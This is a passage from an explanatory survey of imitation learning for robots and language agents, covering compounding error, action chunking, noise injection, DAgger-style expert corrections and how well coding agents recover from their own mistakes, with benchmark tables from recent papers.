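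Experiments in the same paper varied task length from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, where a simulated figure learns to walk, and Beamrider, an Atari game where the player shoots enemies. For each length, a new network with the same design as the expert's learned from the expert's trajectories, and rewards were rescaled so that the expert always averaged 1. The loss in reward hardly changed with length in Walker2d. It fell slightly in Beamrider, perhaps because longer trajectories contain more examples.

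Two other tasks show where this does not hold. In one, a small language model had to close a series of brackets in the right order, and its loss rose with length. The expert's network also became more complex by a standard measure, because tracking more brackets is harder. In the other, a simple driving game, both the complexity and the loss rose only a little.

Language agents meet several of the theory's conditions. They choose from a finite list of tokens, they use the same network at every step, and a final set of tests gives a fixed total reward. It is less clear that the expert's rule stays equally simple as tasks get longer. A 500-step repair may involve kinds of reasoning that a 50-step repair doesn't. If so, the agent needs more data because it has more to learn.

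The most doubtful condition is that the student can represent the expert's policy. A small model may be unable to reproduce a large one's decisions, and no model can reproduce those of an engineer who acted on information missing from the log. If even the best policy the student can represent differs from the expert on 0.1% of steps, the possible loss over 500 steps is again about R × 500 × 0.001, or half the total reward, and more data won't reduce it.

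### Why continuous actions are different

A language model can repeat an expert's command exactly, but a robot that should push with a force of 3.20 newtons may push with 3.21. It then differs from the expert in every attempt, so q is 1 and the bound R × q is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which n examples are enough to learn the right action to within about 1/n, but the expected rate of exact matches is zero.

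What matters then is how far a small error spreads. A system is *stable* if the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially. Suppose a vehicle drives along a shallow channel that guides it back towards the middle. If x is its distance from the middle and u is the steering correction, then

x(next) = 0.5x + u.

If nobody steers, the deviation halves at each step, so 8 centimetres becomes 4, then 2, then 1. Even if a faulty controller adds 1 centimetre at every step, starting from no deviation, the total never exceeds 2 centimetres.

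Now suppose the expert always starts in the middle and never steers, so every record in the log reads "x = 0, u = 0". A learner may conclude that the rule is u = 0.6x. This fits the log perfectly, but when the learner drives,

x(next) = 0.5x + 0.6x = 1.1x.

A deviation of 1 millimetre grows to 12 centimetres after 50 steps and to almost 14 metres after 100. The channel and the expert's driving were both stable, but the learner's reactions made the vehicle unstable. This instability did not show up in the log because the log contained no deviations.

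This learner could have stayed safe by never steering. Simchowitz and colleagues remove that option with two possible systems, each with two coordinates. Both systems are stable if nobody acts, and each is stable under its own expert, but the learner can't tell from the log which one it faces. The log shows only how the expert reacts to the second coordinate. Copying those reactions cancels the second coordinate's influence on the first. In one of the systems, that influence kept the first coordinate under control.

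With one choice of constants, each step multiplies a deviation in the first coordinate by 1.5 + a in one system and by −0.875 + a in the other, where a is the strength of the learner's reaction to the deviation. Choosing a = −1.5 removes the deviation in the first system but more than doubles its size at every step in the second. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, makes the deviation grow by 19% per step in both systems, so a deviation of 1 millimetre exceeds 3 centimetres after 20 steps.

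From this pair, Simchowitz and colleagues built a family of problems in which the error during deployment is at least proportional to

1.05ᵀ × (smallest achievable error on the expert's data),

until it reaches a ceiling. The factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The result covers every method that learns only from the log, including offline reinforcement learning, provided its policy is *simple*. A simple policy changes its action smoothly as the state changes, reacts only to the current state, and adds the same random noise everywhere, if any.

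Some policies that aren't simple can avoid this growth. Suppose each step multiplies a deviation by either 1.2 or −1.2, and the learner doesn't know which. A policy with memory can observe the result of its first action, work out the sign, and cancel the deviation from then on. But if a system has enough dimensions and is unstable without control, mistakes can grow by a factor as large as 2ᵀ over T steps, which is about a million after 20 steps. In that case only different data would help, because neither memory nor randomness in the policy prevents the growth.

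In simulations of the stable construction, the cloned policy's error on held-out expert data fell during training, but its error when controlling the system rose. A developer who checked only the error on expert data would have kept training. Random actions eventually did better than every learned policy, because the system settled down by itself when the actions didn't depend on its state.

The theorem describes a worst case. The loss didn't grow in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that cloning a smooth, stabilising expert avoids the exponential growth if the logged states are spread out enough around the expert's usual path.

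The theorem mostly doesn't apply to language agents, because they choose among tokens and can read their own history. It may still apply to a robot controlled by a language model, even if the model writes its motor commands as tokens, because rounding each command to the nearest token leaves a small error that can compound.

### Playing several actions without looking

Robot developers commonly use *action chunking*, in which they train a policy to predict a short sequence of actions from one observation and carry out the whole sequence before observing again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can prevent errors from growing exponentially in a system that is stable without feedback.

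Suppose the learner's model of the channel is wrongly x(next) = −0.5x + u. With the rule u = 0.6x, the model predicts that the deviation will shrink to a tenth of its size at every step. From a deviation of 1 centimetre, the learner therefore plans the corrections 0.6, 0.06, 0.006 and 0.0006. In the real channel, these corrections take the deviation from 1 to 1.1, 0.61, 0.31 and 0.16. After four steps, the learner measures the deviation again and makes a new plan from this much smaller value. If it had measured and replanned at every step, the deviation would have grown to 1.46 after four steps.

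The learner is as wrong as before, but it reacts less often, so the channel has time to correct the error. Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough chunks, the error during deployment is at most a constant times the error on the expert's data, however long the task is. The chunks can be short, because the required length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants. The proof assumes that the learner's plan would be stable in the system as the learner models it, which is true here.

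One test of chunking used Tool Hang, a simulated task in which a robot arm assembles a stand and hangs a tool on it. The expert was a deterministic trained policy that saw the full state. Carrying out several actions at a time raised the success rate considerably, up to a point, while predicting several actions and using only the first helped much less. The arm's built-in controller keeps it stable by tracking the requested positions. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner without such a controller, chunking made the results much worse.

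Two papers from August 2026 question whether this explains the success of chunking on ordinary robot data. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) used Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. They found that a person's action was easiest to predict from what the camera had shown ten steps earlier, perhaps because people take time to react. A policy that chose a new action at every step, but always from an old observation, did as well as chunking on these tasks, so that performance didn't require making fewer decisions.

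In other settings the delay explained only part of the benefit. A chunking policy learns to predict an action from the current observation, from the previous one, and so on, so it works like several policies with different delays. Lazzati and colleagues matched the performance of chunking by choosing among these delays at random at each step, and often exceeded it by training several such policies and combining them. They agree that chunking reduces compounding error, but they do not agree that it works by shortening the series of decisions.

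Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, give more weight to memory. A person who pauses during a demonstration knows how long the pause has lasted, but a policy given only the last one or two frames has no record of this and may stay still. Executing a chunk, a series of actions chosen in advance, carries the policy through the pause. When Zeng and colleagues replaced the human experts with programs that reacted only to the current state, the policies usually did best by taking a new observation after every action. Policies with a long enough memory also did best this way, even when the experts relied on the past. On a furniture-assembly task, changing the expert mattered much more than adding corrections to reduce compounding error.

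This conflicts with the Tool Hang result, where the expert didn't rely on the past and chunking still helped. Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons. The Tool Hang policies learned from only 50 or 100 trajectories, which leaves larger errors to compound, while theirs learned from at least 200. The Tool Hang expert also succeeded only about 70% of the time, and keeping only its successful attempts may have made its behaviour harder to predict from the current state. Neither paper contradicts the theorem about stable systems. But if their experiments are typical, compounding error is a smaller part of the problem on real robot data than the theory suggests, especially with plenty of demonstrations.

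The case for chunking is weak for language agents. They can usually see their whole history, and errors in a software project don't correct themselves. An agent that issues ten commands without reading the output may continue long after the first has failed.

### Adding noise while the expert acts

The other remedy changes the log. While the expert acts, a program adds small random disturbances to the actions, and the log records the actions the expert intended. In the channel, a disturbance might push the vehicle 5 centimetres from the middle. The expert still doesn't steer, so the log now contains "x = 5, u = 0". A learner with the rule u = 0.6x would be wrong by 3 centimetres on this record, and training would correct it.

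Zhang and colleagues prove that cloning from such a log keeps the error during deployment below a constant times

(T/σ²) × (error on the log),

where σ is the size of the disturbances. The error can therefore grow in proportion to length but not exponentially. This is true even for systems that are unstable when nobody controls them, as long as the expert keeps them stable and both the system and the policies are smooth. The disturbances don't have to reach every possible state, because they push the system furthest in the directions in which the learner's own errors would also grow fastest.

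Half of the trajectories in this result have no disturbances. In many dimensions, random noise almost always moves the system some distance from the expert's path, so a log with noise throughout may contain no examples on the path itself. The program must also record the intended action. On HalfCheetah, recording the disturbed action instead ruined the policy.

The comparison with DAgger used HalfCheetah and Humanoid, a simulated human figure that can fall over, with trajectories of up to 300 steps. DAgger divided its expert trajectories among five rounds of practice and correction. So did DART, a method that adjusts the noise after each round to resemble the learner's errors. Simple noise needed only one round of data collection and no attempts by the learner. With enough noise, this simpler method did about as well as the other two on HalfCheetah. It was more reliable on Humanoid, which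 Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to poor attempts by DAgger's learned policies.

The result covers only two simulated bodies, and the published Humanoid comparison has no error bars. Still, it weakens the argument that an agent must act to learn how to recover. An expert can show how to recover if someone disturbs their work, much as Pomerleau's software created images of a van off course.

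A build company could do something similar. In a test copy of a project, its tools could occasionally run a command the engineer hadn't chosen, such as deleting the lock file, and then record the repair. The log would then contain recoveries before any agent had acted. But the theorem covers small disturbances to smooth systems, and deleting a file is neither small nor smooth, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that these examples would be the ones an agent needs.

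### When the learner can't copy the expert

Task length may not be the main reason to let an agent act. Another possible reason is that an expert can then show it what to do in situations the log doesn't cover. Suppose an engineer chooses between two equally good repair tools out of a habit too complex for a small model to learn, and each tool requires a different next command. A cloned model will sometimes pick the tool the engineer wouldn't have used on that project, and the log may not show what to do next. If the engineer can supply the next command at that point, the model doesn't need to learn the habit.

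*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* gives a two-step example of this kind. The expert's first choice follows a very complicated rule, but a simple second action corrects any mistake. DAgger needs only a few attempts to learn the second action, whereas an offline method limited to the same set of policies must learn the complicated rule.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, turn this into a general result. Instead of requiring that the learner can represent the expert's policy, they require only that it can represent the expert's value function Q(s,a), which assumes that the expert takes over after action a. In the example, Q gives both tools the same value, so the engineer's habit doesn't matter. The learner's loss compared with the expert is exactly

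Σ over steps, average over the learner's states, of [Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, learner's action)].

The average is over the states that the learner reaches, and an expert's log doesn't contain all of those. Their method, OVI, therefore asks the expert about them, and learns the policy for one step of the task at a time:

1. Run the policy learned for the earlier steps, and ask the expert for an action in each state it reaches.
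2. Among the candidate value functions, find the one that rates the expert's actions furthest above the learner's.
3. Make the learner more likely to choose actions that this function rates highly, and return to step 2.
4. After enough repetitions, average the learner's policies and move on to the next step of the task.

The learner never sees a reward. At the end, no candidate value function can give the expert a much higher value than the learner, so if the expert's true value function is among the candidates, it can't either. The number of questions depends on the number of candidate value functions, not on the complexity of the expert's policy. For a fixed total reward, the bound on questions grows with the fifth power of the task length T. A variant, OVI+, reduces this to the third power, so a task ten times as long might need 1,000 times as many questions. The bound on the learner's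 own attempts still grows with the fifth power. Cloning and DAgger have bounds that grow more slowly with length, and Viano and colleagues leave open whether methods based on value functions can match them.

No offline method can do the same in general. The counterexample is a set of two-step tasks with only two candidate value functions, one of which is always correct. On these tasks, any method that learns only from expert trajectories needs more of them in proportion to the number of states. OVI needs only one answer from the expert, in a state the expert would never have reached.

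They also tested a simplified version of OVI on four standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The expert's network had two layers of 64 units, and the learners had between 2 and 64 units per layer. With 64 units, cloning and DAgger both worked well on all four tasks. Both got worse as the learner shrank, while OVI still did well with two units per layer. DAgger also queries the expert, so interaction alone wasn't enough, and the learner also had to aim for the expert's results instead of its exact actions.

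Language agents often learn in conditions where this matters. Viano and colleagues point out that a small student usually can't represent a large teacher's policy. The student may find it easier to judge which commands lead to a working build than to reproduce the teacher's choice among them. Viano and colleagues tested networks with at most 64 units per layer, so it is still unknown whether a small language model can represent a large one's value function.

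Developers can at least check whether the student is able to copy the teacher by subtracting the teacher's logarithmic loss from the student's on teacher trajectories held out from training. If the difference keeps shrinking as they add training trajectories, more data is still helping. If it levels off well above zero, more of the same data is unlikely to help, and the remaining mistakes can still add up over a long task.

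## Do agents trained on logs recover from their own errors?

Small mistakes in a long task do little harm if the agent repairs them, but a lot if each one makes the next more likely. Experiments on language models since 2025 have found examples of both.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on a task that needs almost no planning or knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At each turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. All but the two smallest models almost always got the first turn right, yet within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts.

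A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have about an even chance of getting through 69 turns without a mistake. But the models' accuracy fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the fall doesn't come from earlier errors carried over in the total.

The drop in accuracy could come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, larger models did better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues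 call this effect *self-conditioning*.

Their explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a list of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. The agent that imitated an expert at the slot machines made a similar error by treating its own choices as evidence.

Turning on the reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models removed this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had taught them to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely text. Another is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. Training can't be the whole explanation, because the same networks do self-condition when reasoning is off. Models without a reasoning mode still lost accuracy as the share of wrong answers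 rose, even when asked to think step by step.

Showing the other models only the most recent turns also helped. That works for a running total, where the model needs only the last total, but a build agent without a record of the repairs it had tried might repeat them. Asking the models to check their earlier answers gave mixed results, partly because they made mistakes while checking.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows that a model can keep building on a single error. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, processed a series of records and numbered each one. At about the hundredth record, Serval raised the number in the model's history by ten. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the true count came before each later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. A build agent can get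 similar reminders by running the tests or listing the files in a folder, but it has to choose to do so.

In more realistic tasks, it is harder to tell which errors caused which. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 48% resembled self-conditioning in ALFWorld's household tasks, 33% in online shopping, and 20% in GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. They warn that whether a step in these tasks was correct is often a matter of opinion.

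### Failed commands in the agent's history

In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of an agent in ALFWorld. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of attempts with no failed commands, but in only 6.7% of those where failed commands and their error messages made up at least 40% of the history. Hard tasks could cause both the failed commands and the failed attempts, so they stopped attempts a quarter or half of the way through and continued each one in several ways, always from the same state and with the same number of actions left.

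In some continuations they inserted up to three invalid commands and the resulting error messages into the history, and in others they inserted neutral turns of the same length. Neither insertion changed anything in the simulated household. The table shows the change in success rate in percentage points, first for attempts stopped a quarter of the way through and then for those stopped halfway.

| Turns added | Failed commands | Neutral turns | Extra harm from failures |
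|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7, −4.3 | −0.9, −2.3 | 3.8, 2.0 |
| 2 | −5.7, −6.0 | −3.8, −3.0 | 1.9, 3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2, −8.8 | −5.6, −5.9 | 2.6, 2.9 |

The agent therefore does worse after reading about its own failures, even when they did no damage. But with three added turns, about two thirds of the harm came from the extra text, regardless of its content. The failures themselves accounted for two to four points, which is small compared with the 33-point gap between attempts with no failed commands and attempts with many. Much of that gap probably arose because the tasks were harder or the agent was already stuck.

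Wang and colleagues also deleted failures from the history. Deleting one raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and deleting two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points. The second result comes from a different set of attempts, because only some contained two failures. Deletion also shortens the text, which may explain part of the gains.

### How often agents recover

In *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026), language models and human reviewers went through 1,259 recorded attempts at computer and web tasks and marked 1,403 errors. An error counts as recovered if the agent removed the problem without outside help, whether or not it finished the task.

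| Model | Tasks | Errors | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop and browser | 588 | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop and browser | 343 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop and browser | 271 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 | Websites | 201 | 32.8% |

Most recoveries were quick, with a median of two steps on the desktop and three on the web, though one took 78. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the reviewers couldn't find a point at which the agent noticed its error. For example, an agent might flip between two product pages for a while and then pick the right product.

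Of the 727 attempts with marked errors, agents completed the task in 60.0% of those where they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those where they recovered from only some, and 20.6% of those where they recovered from none. Partial recovery was therefore no better than none. Easy tasks may raise both recovery and completion, so these figures don't measure how much recovery itself helps.

Duan and colleagues found one sign that agents learn within an attempt. After recovering from one error, the agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. But some types of error may just be easier to fix, which would produce the same pattern.

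*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) reports much lower recovery rates for Qwen3-8B on two multi-turn tool-use benchmarks. A judging model found errors in 83.7% of the attempts. The agent later corrected 18.7% of the wrong steps, and it corrected all of them in 14.2% of the attempts that had errors. On τ²-Bench, where the agent serves a simulated customer, it corrected all of them in 3.4% of such attempts.

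The two papers count errors differently, so their figures would differ even if they had studied the same attempts. Suppose an agent fixes one mistake immediately and makes another four times in a row without fixing it. Duan and colleagues would count two errors, for a recovery rate of one half, while Li and Cai would count five wrong steps, for a rate of one fifth.

Neither set of rates shows that offline training causes low recovery, because the models had also learned from their own output. The developers of Claude, Kimi and GPT-5 all used reinforcement learning as well as fixed data. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-8B mostly by distillation from larger models, partly on text that the small model had written itself.

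Further practice doesn't necessarily raise recovery rates. When Li and Cai gave Qwen3-8B ordinary reinforcement learning, it made fewer errors but recovered from about the same share of them. This is probably because an agent can earn a reward for the final result by avoiding errors, without learning to repair them. Li and Cai's method saves the environment's state at a point where the agent went in a loop, or where some of its attempts did better than others. The agent continues from that state with a hint from a stronger model, and the hint is then left out in training. This raised the share of corrected steps by 2.5 percentage points over ordinary reinforcement learning, and the share of fully corrected attempts by 2.7 points.

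Wang and colleagues found that the effect of ordinary reinforcement learning varied with the task. They measured how often Qwen3-8B succeeded in attempts that contained an error:

| Training | ALFWorld | Mathematics with code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 49.3% |
| Reward for the final result | 21.0% | 26.2% |
| Reward for the result and for commands that run | 52.4% | 53.6% |

An agent that makes fewer errors may make them on different tasks, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, the fall from 49.3% to 26.2% strongly suggests that acting isn't enough to teach recovery.

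None of these papers gives a recovery rate for an agent trained only on logs. The closest evidence comes from experiments that train the same model on different kinds of data and compare how many tasks it completes.

### DAgger for coding agents

In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to fix bugs in real software projects, using a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the teacher. Their version of DAgger randomly picks the teacher or the student to act on each turn, and picks the teacher less often as training goes on. Even when the student acts, the teacher supplies the action it would have taken, and the student learns to copy it. In a second version, the student starts each attempt and the teacher finishes it.

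They compared both versions with on-policy distillation, supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's successful attempts, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests with automated tests. They used 466 because the other 34 didn't run on their system. They also tested on 100 tasks held back from SWE-Gym, the training collection. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

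| Training | 4B, held-out tasks | 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 8B, held-out tasks | 8B, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 8.0 | 11.6 | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.0 | 22.9 | 12.0 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 16.0 | 23.4 | 16.0 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 16.0 | 24.5 | 17.0 | 27.3 |
| DAgger | 17.0 | 27.3 | 19.0 | 29.8 |

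On SWE-bench Verified, the smaller model solved about 20 more tasks when trained with DAgger than with supervised fine-tuning, and the larger model solved about 30 more. DAgger's lead over on-policy distillation was 17 or 18 tasks. Each solve rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so much of the difference in any single comparison could be due to chance, but DAgger did best at both model sizes and on both sets of tasks.

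Most of the improvement, however, came from imitating logs of the teacher's own attempts. Supervised fine-tuning on these logs raised the smaller model's score by 11.7 points, which is 73% of the 16.1 points gained with DAgger. For the larger model, the share was 71%.

The poor result for reinforcement learning is weak evidence about that method in general. GRPO had only 293 training tasks, compared with 2,338 for the others, and it had little to learn from because it started from models that rarely succeeded.

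Li and colleagues also looked for *covariate shift*, the difference between the situations an agent trained on and those its own actions lead to. They let the 4-billion-parameter students attempt 100 tasks and measured the KL divergence between student and teacher on the text the student had produced. With supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's logs, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training, then rose to 0.126 as the student became less like the teacher in situations its own actions had led to. With DAgger, the divergence fell to about 0.10 and stayed there.

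A lower divergence means that the student acts more like the teacher, which isn't quite the same as recovering from its own errors. Li and colleagues used a model to sort the failed attempts by cause. After supervised fine-tuning, 20.3% of the submitted patches that didn't solve the task contained code that failed to run, compared with 15.9% after DAgger. Among attempts that submitted nothing, repetitive loops were also less common with DAgger, but each method had only about ten such attempts.

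### Letting the expert take over

*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) used a simpler procedure. The student starts a coding task, and an expert model takes over at a randomly chosen turn among the first 30. Nobody tells the expert that another model wrote the earlier turns. If the finished work passes the tests, the student learns from the expert's part. In one example, the student spent 29 turns looking for a bug in the wrong places before the expert took over, found it and fixed it.

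The results below are from SWE-bench Verified, with a 32-billion-parameter student and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the expert. "Corrections" are attempts that the student started and the expert finished.

| Further training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 2,000 expert attempts | 34.4% |
| 3,000 expert attempts | 36.0% |
| 961 expert attempts and 961 corrections | 39.0% |
| 2,000 expert attempts and 961 corrections | 40.0% |

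With roughly the same amount of data, replacing half of the expert's attempts with corrections added 4.6 points, a 13% relative gain. The gain was 14% with a 7-billion-parameter student. Adding about a thousand more expert attempts to the mixture added only one more point.

In *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer and colleagues also measured how the student's attempts drift away from the expert's. They converted the history at each turn into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the student's histories with the expert's. The difference rose sharply between turns 10 and 30 and more slowly after that, even though the student had learned by copying this expert. They point out that some of this drift involves no mistake, because a student may take a different but reasonable approach. Even then, the student ends up in situations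 where it has no example to follow.

If the corrections work because they contain the student's own bad situations, we might expect corrections that begin later to help more. Lauffer and colleagues divided the corrections into three groups by the turn at which the expert took over. Students trained on the earliest group solved 31.0% of the tasks, compared with 32.4% for the middle group and 32.6% for the latest. The results are in the expected order, but the earliest and latest groups differ by only eight tasks out of 500.

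The corrections also don't seem to have stopped students from getting stuck in loops, the most obvious failure to recover. After training on 3,000 expert attempts, a judging model classified the student as stuck in a loop in 50.0% of the cases where it submitted nothing. With corrections in the mixture, the figure was 51.9% or 53.7%. The students trained with corrections may have solved the extra tasks more by finding the right place in the code than by recovering from errors.

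### Logs that contain failures and repairs

Once an expert has corrected a set of attempts, the corrections are also a fixed log. Some researchers have therefore tried to build logs from which agents can learn to recover from their errors.

In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3.5-9B attempt command-line tasks and saved the exact state of the machine after each failure. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then continued from the broken state. The researchers told it that the earlier attempt had failed, but not which tests had failed. They kept about 10,000 of the successful repairs and used 6,000 of them for supervised fine-tuning.

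They followed this with reinforcement learning. In addition to ordinary tasks, the agent received some of its own recent failures and made 16 separate attempts to repair each one, with a reward if the tests passed. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the results were:

| Training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 20.2% |
| Fine-tuning on repairs | 25.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning that includes the agent's own failures | 34.8% |

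A fixed log of repairs thus accounted for 5.6 of the 14.6 points gained. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so the three steps in the table amount to five, two and six more tasks solved. The final model also solved 58.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 45.2% before any of this training.

Even after this training, the agent usually didn't recover from its errors. Xie and colleagues sorted the errors on Terminal-Bench into five types, and the final agent recovered from at most 32% of the errors in each type except mistakes in using commands. One reason may be that the agent received a message in training that its previous attempt had failed, but has to discover this itself during a real task.

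Developers can also put errors into a log on purpose. Xie and colleagues describe TermiGen, which inserts hand-made errors into trajectories and trains a model on the repairs. They object that these errors may not resemble the ones an agent makes by itself, which is plausible, but their results don't test this. In their table, a TermiGen model scores 19.3% on Terminal-Bench, well below their own model. But the two were trained from different starting models, and the one Xie and colleagues used scored 20.2% before training.

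Failed attempts can be useful even without a stronger model. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen (2026) keeps the opening of failed attempts at reasoning problems and has the model continue from there towards a valid solution. With a limited set of problems, adding more flawless solutions to the training data eventually stopped helping, but adding these recoveries improved performance. Reasoning problems are an easy case, though, because the model can abandon a wrong argument without having to undo any damage, such as deleted files.

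By contrast, *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) relabels a failed attempt as a successful attempt at a different task. If a customer wanted a red shirt and the agent ordered a blue one, the record becomes an example of how to order a blue shirt. Relabeling 3,000 trajectories costs about $3 and saves data that developers would otherwise discard. But it can't teach the agent to cancel the mistaken order, because the customer in the relabeled record wanted a blue shirt.

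### Who produced the data and what it contains

The student's own attempts were the worst training data that Lauffer and colleagues tried. Fine-tuning on attempts that the student had made alone and that had passed the tests did little for the 7-billion-parameter model and severely damaged the larger one. The larger model also did worse when they trained it on the whole of each corrected attempt, including the student's part. Its score fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, almost back to where it had started.

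Some attempts that passed the tests still contained long stretches in which the agent read one file after another or repeated the same command. In the 7-billion-parameter experiment, 8.5% of the corrections had this fault. When Lauffer and colleagues included them in the extra training, the share of tasks the student solved in a smaller test set fell from 13.3% to 11%, whereas training without them raised it to 17%.

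The helpful data paired the student's situations with the expert's actions. DAgger does the same, as do the repairs by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The early experience method is a partial exception because the agent tries its own alternatives in the expert's situations, but it still copies only the expert's actions. So when an agent learns by imitation, it matters who got into the situation, but it matters more who demonstrates the recovery.

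For the coding agents, training on logs of the teacher's own attempts achieved a little over 70% of what DAgger did, and teaching the student in situations it had reached itself added the rest. Expert attempts contributed a smaller share in Lauffer and colleagues' experiment, where 2,000 of them raised the score by 3.2 points and the mixture with corrections raised it by 7.8. But that student had already learned from 2,000 attempts by the same expert, so it had less to gain from more of them. Teachers' logs seem to provide most of the benefit at first, with corrections becoming more valuable once the student has learned what it can from those logs.

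It is less clear whether the mistakes in the log have to be the student's own. A build agent might learn just as much from seeing an engineer repair projects damaged by another agent, or at random by a program. In simulated walking and running, random disturbances during the expert's demonstrations worked about as well as DAgger. None of the experiments with language agents compares repairs of the student's mistakes with the same number of repairs of another's. Xie and colleagues also did not train a model on ordinary attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so some of their 5.6 points may come from imitating a strong model rather than from the repairs.

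*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) argues for using the agent's own recent mistakes, because its mistakes change as it learns and a collection of repairs goes out of date. The method turns each failed tool call during training into a new exercise, in which the agent gets another model's explanation of the error and tries several ways to recover. It raised Qwen3-8B's recovery rate by 5.7 percentage points and its overall accuracy from 42.75% to 46.75%.

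When Li and Cai tried the same method on their two benchmarks, it raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 39.6 to 42.0 but lowered Qwen3-4B's from 33.2 to 32.0. A weak model may rarely recover from its own mistakes, however often it practises, and it then needs examples of recovery from another source.

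## Do tests on logs predict how a new agent will behave?

Off-policy evaluation was accurate when Yahoo! chose among about 20 news stories, but not when Landesberg and Narayan applied it to whole chatbot responses. More recent tests cover tasks with many steps.

### Switching models partway through a task

Some developers save money by sending easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large model, which they call *routing*. Some agents also switch models between the steps of one task. Developers can evaluate a routing rule without new runs by looking up what each model did in earlier recordings. This works for separate questions, because the choice of model doesn't affect which question comes next. When an agent switches models partway through a task, it works only if the recording still applies after the switch.

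Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, tested this with two Qwen3 models, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 14 billion, on bug reports from SWE-bench Verified. The procedure had four steps:

1. One model attempts a task, and the software records its commands.
2. At a point 30% or 70% of the way through, the software opens a fresh copy of the project and reruns the recorded commands up to there.
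3. The other model reads the history so far and finishes the task.
4. As a control, the first model also continues from the same point.

Rerunning the commands recreated the earlier situation almost perfectly. Of 11,702 rerun commands, only one ended with a different success or error code.

The control is necessary because a model may act differently when rerun, even when set to always pick the most likely next token. The table shows *replay validity*, Gonuguntla's term for how much of the rest of the recording each new run matched before its first different command.

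| Recorded model | Point of the switch | Same model continues | Other model continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 27.3% | 3.2% |
| Small | 70% | 62.7% | 34.4% |
| Large | 30% | 73.8% | 8.0% |
| Large | 70% | 85.8% | 39.4% |

After an early switch, at least 92% of the remaining recorded steps no longer applied. About three quarters of these runs differed from the recording at the first command. The small model often differed from its own recording too, probably because the software ran it with low-precision numbers, where tiny rounding differences can change a word.

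Replay validity is a strict measure. If an agent lists the same folder with a different command from the recorded one, every later step counts as invalid. Nearly all of the small model's control runs departed from the recording, but none of them changed whether the task succeeded. Low replay validity therefore doesn't prove that the recorded result is wrong.

Gonuguntla also found that five of the 358 runs with a switch ended differently from the original attempt, compared with none of the 359 controls. In three of the five, the large model solved a task that the small one had failed. In the other two, the small model failed the only task that the large one had solved. If switches had no effect, all five changes would fall among the switched runs about 3% of the time. But the changes involve only three tasks, and if we count each task once, the chance is about 12%.

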